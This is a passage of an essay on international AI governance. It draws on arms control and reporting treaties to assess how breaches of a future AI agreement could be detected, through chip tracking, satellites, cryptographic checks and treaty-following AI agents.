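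Iran is a better test of penalties, because the great powers agreed about it for a time and later did not. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites there. IAEA inspectors investigated, and the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006. Russia and China supported several rounds of sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted tight limits and extensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The prospect of relief mattered as well as the sanctions, since Iran would have had little reason to agree if they had been permanent.

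The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran then began to reduce its compliance. The US withdrawal was more damaging than a false accusation, because it meant a state could lose the reward for compliance even when inspectors confirmed it was complying.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had an unusual rule that prevented vetoes from blocking sanctions. If a participant complained that Iran had broken its commitments, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote, so a single veto could bring the penalty into force, as with WTO panel reports. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China declared the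 step invalid, which limited its effect because each government has to enforce UN sanctions itself.

By then the inspections had largely stopped. The IAEA board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*), and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026). American forces joined the attack. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA because, it said, the agency had not condemned the strikes (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Shortly before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The strikes damaged Iran's factories but also left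 inspectors no longer knowing where that uranium was.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending it, and the IAEA's director said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran still refused access to the bombed sites. On 9 September the agency's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access impossible, while its president offered inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

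The Council met on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions. In November, Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). *Fars* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Парламентская газета, reports that the head of parliament's national security committee said it was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave.

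In 2006 and 2026, the IAEA board sent the UN Security Council essentially the same message, that Iran was not cooperating with inspectors. The Council punished Iran after the first message but has not done so after the second, mainly because Russia and China changed their position. An AI agreement that relied on the Council would have the same weakness, because a permanent member could block penalties against a friendly state as well as against itself.

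### Small treaties between military rivals

The treaties with the strictest inspections have had only two main parties. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 by 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. The START treaty of 1991 cut long-range missiles and bombers by about 30 percent and the warheads they carried by 40 percent, according to Downs and colleagues.

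Neither of these treaties listed punishments, so the enforcement school found them hard to explain. But each government knew that if it cheated, the other could rebuild its forces. For the Soviet Union, that would have meant American missiles returning to western Europe, within minutes' flight of Soviet territory. Inspections strengthened this threat by giving each side a better chance of noticing a breach in time to respond.

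Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and claimed that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. Years of talks did not resolve the dispute, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. It could then build such missiles, but Russia could also deploy its own openly.

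New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. They paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023. The next month Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the United States later revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both said they would keep to the limits, but neither could fully verify that the other was doing so. The treaty allowed only one extension, which they had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

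Inspections had worked for years without serious dispute. They stopped because relations collapsed over a war unrelated to the treaty's terms. An AI agreement between the United States and China could face the same danger in a crisis over Taiwan, even with better inspection technology.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspections. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the size and number of their warships, and they scrapped or cancelled dozens of battleships. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, though American officials relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 tons for extra protection.

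That clause was ambiguous, but this cannot explain the Japanese breaches, which were systematic and often secret. The United States failed to detect most of them. When American officials knew of or suspected a breach, domestic politics discouraged them from responding. Downs and colleagues cite a 1961 article by the strategist Fred Iklé, "After Detection—What?", which argued that detecting a breach matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. Japan gave notice in 1934 and left the treaty two years later without being penalized for its violations.

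### A test ban that 44 states must ratify

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time, so the list included every country that seemed able to build a bomb. The aim of binding them all was reasonable, since few governments would give up testing for good while a rival could still test.

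More than 175 states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it is not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying, while India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

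A rule of this kind can fail even when every state on the list is likely to ratify. Suppose each has a 95 percent chance of doing so and decides independently:

| States that must ratify | Chance that the treaty takes effect |
|---|---|
| All 44 | 10 percent |
| Any 40 of the 44 | 93 percent |
| 2 named states | 90 percent |

Governments do not decide independently whether to ratify, which can make it harder for a treaty to enter into force. An essential state can hold out for concessions, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol, and Pakistan has little reason to ratify before India does. Requiring ratification by any 40 of the 44 states would prevent a single state from blocking the treaty, but the four missing states could be the ones that matter most. An AI agreement should therefore not require ratification by states that are merely desirable members before it enters into force.

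The test ban has not entered into force, but this has had limited consequences so far. An international network of stations monitors for explosions, and it detected all six North Korean tests. Members cannot demand on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion between 1998 and 2025. The managerial school could cite this as compliance without penalties. But the older nuclear powers had already carried out some 2,000 tests and could maintain their weapons with computer simulations, so they gave up less by not testing than a newcomer would.

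### Detection, punishment and membership compared

| Treaty | Members | Inspection | Penalty | Known or alleged breaches | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost 190 | None | Complaint to Security Council | Secret Soviet programme | Protests |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Routine visits; unused right to challenge inspections | Loss of rights; referral to Security Council | Syrian attacks; accusations against Russia | Syria lost its vote; Russia lost its council seat; some states imposed sanctions or used force |
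| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 191, counting North Korea | Safeguards; voluntary Additional Protocol | Referral to Security Council | Iraq, North Korea, Iran | Sanctions, negotiated deals, military strikes |
| INF Treaty | 2 at signing | Intrusive until 2001 | Other side may withdraw | Russian cruise missile | United States withdrew |
| New START | 2 | Up to 18 a year until 2020 | Other side may withdraw | Russia refused inspections | United States revoked inspectors' visas; treaty expired |
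| Washington Naval Treaty | 5 | None | None specified | Oversized ships | Almost none |
| Test ban | Not in force; over 175 ratifications | Monitoring stations; no on-site inspections yet | None until in force | None proved | None |

Inspectors rarely made the first discovery. An exiled group exposed Iran's secret sites, defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme, and it took a war to reveal the full extent of Iraq's programme. North Korea's plutonium is an exception. Inspectors were more useful for settling whether an accusation was true. The IAEA confirmed within about a year that Iran had hidden nuclear work, whereas governments argued for thirteen years about the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Wasil and colleagues conclude that effective verification will probably be a necessary foundation for any international AI agreement. The record supports this as long as verification includes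 national intelligence and protection for informants as well as inspections.

Heavy penalties were imposed on weaker states and only sometimes changed their conduct. Threats brought Syria into the Chemical Weapons Convention, and sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, but North Korea kept its nuclear weapons. No treaty body imposed a comparable penalty on the United States, Russia or China. When Russia broke or suspended an agreement, the United States' main option was to respond in kind, which left both sides less constrained. Those cases are the closest precedent for a breach by either of the two leading AI powers. A treaty between such powers lasts while both governments prefer it to renewed competition, and inspections help mainly by showing each government that the other still prefers the treaty.

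Strict inspection did not keep most countries out of the chemical or nuclear treaties. Few states stayed out of the NPT and then built bombs, but they included the ones the treaty most needed. If a treaty has very few members, a state outside it that was unimportant at the start may become important later. China never belonged to the INF Treaty and built up a large force of the missiles the treaty banned. In 2017 an American admiral estimated that about 95 percent of China's missiles would have breached the treaty if China had been a member, and American officials later cited those missiles as one reason for leaving.

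## Can breaches of an AI agreement be detected?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests, but they differed over the number of inspections. The Soviet Union would accept three a year on its territory, and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Without inspectors, neither could always tell an underground test from an earthquake. That summer they and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' borders, and underground testing continued for decades.

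The ability to detect breaches limits how much an AI agreement can demand of states. The more a rule tempts them to cheat, the more likely detection must be for a given penalty to deter them. The evidence must also arrive before the cheating state can use the model it has trained.

### What a breach would leave behind

A cap on training computation is the easiest of the common proposals to check. Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, which take up space, draw power and give off heat. Satellites can photograph the buildings that house the chips, electricity companies can measure their power use, and chipmakers and cloud companies have sales and billing records.

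Large data centres are easier for outsiders to detect than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can detect most sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, but that detection becomes much less reliable below that size. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts. In one test the paper cites, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The paper acknowledges that the figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. It does not rule out that a state could hide a site equivalent to even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if it tried.

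The four complete proposals they compared set caps between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The table shows roughly how long sites of different sizes would take to reach a cap, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Cap on operations | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10²⁵ | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
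| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

Satellites could therefore help a great deal in detecting breaches of the highest cap, because only a very large site could break it in a reasonable time. They would help little with the lowest cap, which comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. That draft relies on chip tracking instead and would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s.

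If an agreement requires safety tests, other governments can see that a test was due when a company releases a model, but not whether the company tested that model or a safer version. The tests would also have to measure the right things. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought secure hardware could help confirm which model an evaluator had tested, but that the science of evaluation was too young to establish many important properties. If a company or an army used a model only internally, outsiders would see no release and might not know that a test was due.

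A ban on certain research, such as work on AI systems that improve their own training, would be much harder to check. Such research may produce an idea that researchers can test on a few chips. Their colleagues or an intelligence agency reading their messages might know about it, but satellites would not detect it. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include monitoring where AI researchers work, and both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If many researchers suddenly left universities, that could suggest a secret project but would not reveal what they were studying.

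Limits on weapons may be even harder to verify. Two drones can look identical even if only one needs a person's approval to fire, because the difference is in software that the operator can change. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that AI has no comparable method. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Each government may keep the promise because it does not want software to start a war, but the other would have to trust that it was doing so.

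In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reached a similar ranking. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI weapons, they expected the same effort to improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited". They judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool chips or money in a joint project, since members can see how a shared institution uses them.

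### The main methods and their readiness

Most proposals start by tracking AI chips, because few companies can make them. Fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A register could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Inspectors would check that a random sample of the declared chips was still there, and cameras would show whether any left the building.

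After inspectors locate a chip, they still need to find out what it is doing. Operators could declare every job they run, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results match. If 1 percent of the declared jobs were false, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false job. Inspectors would also add up the declared work. If the total were close to the most the chips could have done, they would have had too little time left for a large secret run.

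Less intrusive checks infer the type of work from outside measurements. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators trying to disguise their work. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of the false-alarm rate. Even a low rate would matter because there are so many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a method wrongly flagged one innocent site in twenty, inspectors would have about 50 false alarms to investigate among 1,000 large sites, but 1,000 among 20,000 smaller ones.

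Employees could provide evidence about any of the four rules, including a research ban. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on people: national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. The others are security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The first three need little preparation, but how well they would work is uncertain because it depends on how many employees know about a breach and how loyal they are. They have a good record in arms control, where defectors and exiles exposed secret programmes that inspectors had missed or could not visit.

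Combining layers improves detection but can also increase false accusations. Suppose each of the six layers has a 30 percent chance of catching a breach and a 2 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest state. If members punished a state whenever any layer flagged it, they would punish 88 percent of cheats and 11 percent of honest states. If they required flags from at least two layers, they would punish 58 percent of cheats and fewer than 1 percent of honest states. These figures assume that the layers are fully independent, which is optimistic when several rely on the same employees.

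The table gives published estimates of how soon the main methods could be ready. Scher and Thiergart describe theirs as rough.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns declared chips and where they are | Under a year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | Feasible now | Scher and Thiergart |
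| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Usable now above about 10 megawatts | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Power records | Large electricity loads | Usable now for rough detection | Ansari |
| Secure location signals from new chips | Roughly where a chip is | At least 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Where a chip is and what it is doing | 1 to 2 years to develop, 1 more to install | Scher and Thiergart |
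| Meter built into new chips | How many operations a chip performs | 18 months to 4 years to develop, 4 more to spread | Ansari |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any breach | Little preparation needed | Baker and colleagues |

Estimates for added hardware vary. Harack and colleagues thought that some devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work, because they can be simpler than AI chips and made with older technology. All of these estimates assume that governments want the tools and pay for them.

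### What engineers have built and tested

Some tools now exist as prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot system for rerunning declared work on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the checks and publishes the results, including failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record all traffic into and out of a data centre without needing a processor that both sides trust. A rack holds at most a few dozen chips of the kind Amodo uses, so these projects are still far from monitoring a site with 100,000.

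Location checks are closer to widespread use, because the United States wants to stop companies from smuggling its chips to China. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require inspections, company statements or signals from the chips to confirm the chips' locations. The semiconductor industry's trade association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since said it will require certain overseas cloud companies to verify the location of their chips.

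*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes export controls as a chance to test methods for later AI agreements. Among other methods, it suggests a live video tour of a data centre in which an auditor directs the camera. Such tests would provide useful experience, but an export check only has to satisfy the American government. Under an AI agreement, China would have little reason to accept an American company's word about chips in the United States.

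In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Until those tools are ready, a pause on training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a non-specialist. Inspectors can easily confirm that a building has no power, but a shutdown would also stop the data centre's harmless work. Governments would therefore give up much more by joining than they would if inspectors could tell permitted work from prohibited training.

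### The conflict between inspection and secrecy

A government may refuse effective monitoring because it would reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but the same information may help a rival attack it. For example, an inspector who counts missiles learns where they are. Sometimes one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, so they cannot reach a deal even if both would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

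The problem could be worse for AI because an inspector who copied a model's files would have the model itself, whereas a missile inspector cannot take away a missile. Full access to a data centre could also reveal a company's training methods or the questions an intelligence agency asks AI systems. The United States rejected inspections for biological weapons partly to protect commercial and defence secrets, and both it and China would have more to protect in their leading AI laboratories.

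Governments can make inspections easier to accept by keeping AI data centres away from secret military sites, as Harack and colleagues recommend. They can also agree to delay some checks until the information is less sensitive. But a delay gives a cheating government more time, so it suits a reporting rule better than a limit on training.

### Proving compliance without revealing the model

Cryptography may allow inspectors to check a computation without seeing the data behind it. Harack and colleagues describe a system that works roughly as follows:

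1. When a data centre runs a job, its hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that depends on the exact code and data but does not reveal them.
2. The operator gives the other side the string. If anyone later altered the code or data, they would no longer match it.
3. To check a job, the operator sends the original code and data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together.
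4. Computers there confirm that the material matches the string, test whether the job followed the rules, and report only the result.

The same method could support a required safety test. The neutral data centre would test a model, and commitments from the company's own servers would show whether they were running that model. The inspecting side could keep its test questions secret so that the company could not train a model to pass them. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, notes that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance this way without giving up their secrets.

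Each side would still have to trust the equipment. Some leading AI chips can already run a program without exposing its data, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against the most capable governments. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip for hidden features without destroying it, so Harack and colleagues also proposed putting the verification hardware in the network, where it could be simple enough for both sides to inspect or manufacture together. They said the cost and difficulty of this approach needed more research.

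Scher and Thiergart considered a simpler method especially promising. Inspectors would give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's answers to users, but not the far larger amounts of data that many groups exchange when training a model together. Inspectors would need access to the building and its cables, but not to any code.

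American and Chinese researchers have begun to discuss verification methods together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), whose authors include Chinese, American and European researchers, concludes that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing.

### Existing chips and better algorithms

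Registers work best for chips that have not been made yet. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. Identifying a chip's owner also doesn't establish where the chip is, and Epoch's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the chips. An agreement would therefore begin with declarations that nobody could fully check, as nuclear inspections did in North Korea.

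Members would have to keep lowering a training cap as algorithms improved. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggested lowering it when a model matched an earlier level of performance with less computation. Each reduction would make breaches harder to detect. If a dangerous model needed a site with 100,000 H100s today and the requirement halved every year, it would fall below 10,000 in less than four years. Satellites become unreliable at detecting sites below that size. On Ansari's figures, meters built into chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread.

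Koopmanschap and Barten found that these trends weaken some methods more than others. Inspectors can monitor declared chips in large or small clusters, and the supply of new chips will probably remain concentrated for some years. Finding hidden sites is the method most likely to fail. Developers may also learn to train a model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Harack and colleagues assumed that they would, and concluded that verification would have to cover small sites too.

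A ban on research into more efficient training could slow the fall in the threshold and so help a cap on computation last longer. But the ban would be among the hardest rules to check, so members could not be confident that others were obeying it.

Imperfect verification can still be useful. Scher and Thiergart suggested that it should aim to make a violation many times more difficult, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. If monitoring left a government with only 1,000 hidden chips instead of 100,000, the same run would take about 100 times as long. That would greatly reduce the lead the government could expect from cheating, at least until better algorithms made 1,000 chips enough.

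### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building compliance into AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would obey its government's instructions except when doing so would breach a particular treaty. It would refuse, for example, to buy chips for a prohibited data centre. The article argues that such agents would let states make commitments that carry themselves out and that other states can verify, if developers and lawyers can solve the remaining problems. The more work a government gave these agents, the harder it would be to break the treaty without involving people who might object or talk.

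The other members would have to verify the agents, which would bring back most of the earlier difficulties. Tests in a neutral data centre could show that an agent refused in the situations the testers had thought of. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably build such agents from current systems with a few years of research, but that doing so with far more capable systems might be extremely difficult. Members would also need proof that the government was running the agent they had tested, which requires the same commitments and trusted hardware as a safety test. To be sure the government had no unrestricted agents elsewhere, they would have to find any chips it had hidden.

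Treaty-following agents could still reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. Members could test an agent once and then confirm that it had not changed, without seeing the orders it received. This would be most valuable for military uses, where governments are least willing to show what they are doing. The check would be practical for an agent in a data centre, but much less practical for one in a drone that other members are not allowed to inspect.

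Someone would also have to decide what the treaty means. A government that trained its own agents could teach them an interpretation that suited it, much as American lawyers reinterpreted the 1972 missile defence treaty to suit their government. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or giving the treaty its own rules of interpretation and a body to settle disputes. That body's published rulings could serve as test cases for every member's agents.

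## What reporting achieves, and the AI agreements that rely on it

Until inspectors have better tools, governments can ask one another for information. Several existing AI agreements rely on reports, and others do not require even those. Chayes and Chayes expected much of enforcement to come from openness, but this works only if states submit their reports and the reports are roughly true.

### How a report could change what a state does

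Reports can reassure a government that would keep a rule if it trusted others to keep it. Suppose a government will limit its training runs only if it is at least 80 percent sure that its rival is doing the same, and it is now 70 percent sure. The rival then reports that it has kept the limit. A cheating rival would report the same thing, so if nobody can check the report, the government should still be 70 percent sure. If checks would expose half of all false reports, a report that passes them raises the government's confidence to 82 percent, and the government limits its runs. If checks would expose only a third, its confidence would rise to 78 percent, and it would not limit them.

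Reassurance that a rival is complying gives a government no reason to comply if it would gain by exceeding the limit whatever the rival did. An honest report of the rival's compliance would only show the government that it could get ahead by exceeding the limit.

Reports also let outsiders compare states. Since 2001 the US State Department has graded other countries on their efforts against human trafficking. The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in 2015 that countries given harsh grades were more likely to criminalize trafficking afterwards. But the United States can cut some aid to countries with the lowest grade, so embarrassment may not be the only reason they acted. Comparison can also lead people to raise a score without improving the conduct it measures. The World Bank ended its ranking of business regulations in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data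 for China, Saudi Arabia and two other countries.

Journalists, courts and campaigners can use a published report against their own government. Simmons and the legal scholar Cosette Creamer studied the reports that governments submit under the UN Convention against Torture. They found that torture tended to become less common in countries that had taken part in more rounds of reporting. A government that already meant to stop torture would probably report more often too, so reporting may explain only part of the decline.

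The best-known evidence about companies comes from a 1986 American law that made factories publish the quantities of toxic chemicals they released. Reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, although the law did not require factories to release less. Some of the fall came from new estimation methods, and some factories were responding to other environmental laws. Still, managers who had never added up their factory's releases now had to explain the total to their neighbours.

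Finally, a report can warn other countries of danger. The Soviet Union said nothing in public about the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted a convention requiring prompt notice of such accidents.

A state's failure to answer can also warn others. European security rules allow a state to demand an explanation of unusual military activity within 48 hours. Ukraine made such a demand in February 2022 about the Russian troops near its border. Russia did not answer, and it invaded less than two weeks later. The rule made the danger clearer but had no effect on Russia's plans.

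Penalties can do the most harm to reporting that serves as early warning. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa quickly told the world about the omicron variant of the coronavirus, and dozens of countries responded by banning flights from the region. A health ministry deciding whether to report the next variant would remember those bans, even though they were not meant as a punishment. If an AI agreement cut off a state's chip supply whenever one of its developers reported a serious accident, governments would hear about fewer accidents. Negotiators could avoid this by reserving penalties for accidents that a state conceals.

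### How many states report, and who checks

The Biological Weapons Convention has the weakest of three well-known reporting systems. Since 1987 its members have exchanged annual reports on their high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 2010 only around 70 of 163 members submitted one, and the share did not pass half until the early 2020s. A small support unit in Geneva collects the reports and circulates them without translating them, but it has no mandate to check them. Many members keep their reports private, which removes most of the domestic pressure on them.

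The Soviet Union took part from the first year, while it was running its secret weapons programme. Governments that are not breaking the treaty also leave things out of their returns. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had built a small germ factory and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb without listing either project in its returns. American officials described the work as defensive, but other members had no way to confirm that, and listing the projects might have reassured them.

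Only about half the members of the ozone agreement had fully reported at first, but in recent years nearly all 198 have submitted annual figures on the chemicals they make, import and export. The Multilateral Fund pays for the offices that collect these figures in developing countries, and it requires independent checks of national totals before releasing some of its money. In 1994 members also decided that a developing country that took this help but still did not report its starting level could lose its ten-year delay. Ozone reporting is therefore a poor example of what reporting can achieve without rewards or penalties.

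Near-complete reports can also be wrong, as the illegal production of CFC-11 showed. A similar gap between reported and actual emissions appeared with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant. The measures that China and India had reported should have cut world emissions by almost 90 percent between 2014 and 2017, but atmospheric scientists found in 2020 that emissions had instead reached a record high.

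The Paris Agreement requires countries to submit a transparency report every two years, with leeway for the poorest countries and small island states. Fewer than half the members submitted the first report by the deadline at the end of 2024, and the number submitted passed 100 during 2025. Expert teams check whether each report follows the guidelines, but they are not allowed to judge whether a country's target is adequate. In 2021 the *Washington Post* compared countries' own figures with independent estimates and found that the countries' figures left out between 8.5 and 13.3 billion tonnes of emissions a year, partly because governments had claimed that forests absorbed very large amounts.

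| | Biological returns | Ozone data | Paris transparency reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members that report | Fewer than half until the early 2020s | Nearly all | Fewer than half by the first deadline; over 100 later |
| Who checks | Nobody | Secretariat and a committee of members; independent checks for some funding | Expert review teams |
| Known problems | Secret programmes missing; many returns not public | CFC-11 and HFC-23 emissions missing | Old or incomplete data; doubtful forest figures |
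| Result of not reporting | None | Possible loss of funding or other benefits | Discussion with a committee |

Wealthy countries do not always report. In April 2025 the United States missed the deadline for its yearly emissions inventory under the 1992 climate convention. It had never done so before, and it faced no penalty. The administration no longer wanted to supply the figures, which left the convention without data from the country with the second-highest emissions.

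In all three systems, outsiders (defectors, journalists, and scientists with their own instruments) revealed the most important errors. Written declarations were still useful because they gave these outsiders something to compare their evidence with, as with CFC-11. Registers of AI chips could likewise be compared with satellite images, though no existing AI agreement requires such a register.

### AI agreements and what they require

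The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* describes the Council's framework convention as the world's first internationally binding legal text on AI. The Council, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention to signature in September 2024. The table lists it with the other main agreements and processes, most of which are political statements.

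| Agreement or process | Supporters | Duties | Reporting | Consequences of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | 193 states, including China; the US was then outside UNESCO | Non-binding principles | Every four years | None |
| Hiroshima Process (2023) | The G7 and about 50 other countries; not China | Voluntary code for developers | Companies publish answers through the OECD | None |
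| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU; US and China | Study risks together | None | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU; US but not China | Work towards risk thresholds | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | More than a dozen states and the EU had signed by September 2025; US but not China | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Within two years of joining, then periodically | None specified; members negotiate over disputes |
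| Paris summit statement (2025) | About 60 signatories; China but not the US or UK | General aims for inclusive and sustainable AI | None | None |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members | None on states | Panel publishes an annual assessment | None |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | More than 80 countries; US and China | Voluntary cooperation | None | None |
| Military AI declaration, A Coruña (2026) | 35 countries; neither the US nor China | Non-binding principles | None | None |
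| US-China dialogue and channel (2026) | US and China | Hold talks; set up a channel for incidents | No published rules | None |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | None yet | Human control, openness, independent checks | Developers report incidents | None announced |

The Council of Europe convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. A year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it. It also exempts much of what worries governments about advanced AI. Members do not have to apply it to national security activities, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could affect people's rights, so a company could carry out a very large training run without coming under the convention.

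During the negotiations, the United States and several other countries opposed applying the rules to private companies in the same way as to public bodies. The final text lets each member choose whether to apply the principles directly to companies or deal with them in other ways. This concession may have helped persuade the United States to sign. But signing only obliges it not to defeat the convention's purpose, and President Trump, who took office four months later, was far more hostile to international rules on AI.

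### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. US Vice President Kamala Harris and a Chinese vice minister both attended. Friends of Europe's *AI regulation* calls the vice minister's presence the most unusual feature of a mainly Western event. In its chair's statement, the UK government reported that participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, but disagreed about which risks should come first. The summit's declaration committed them to little beyond working together to understand these risks. An international group of scientists then began producing regular safety reports.

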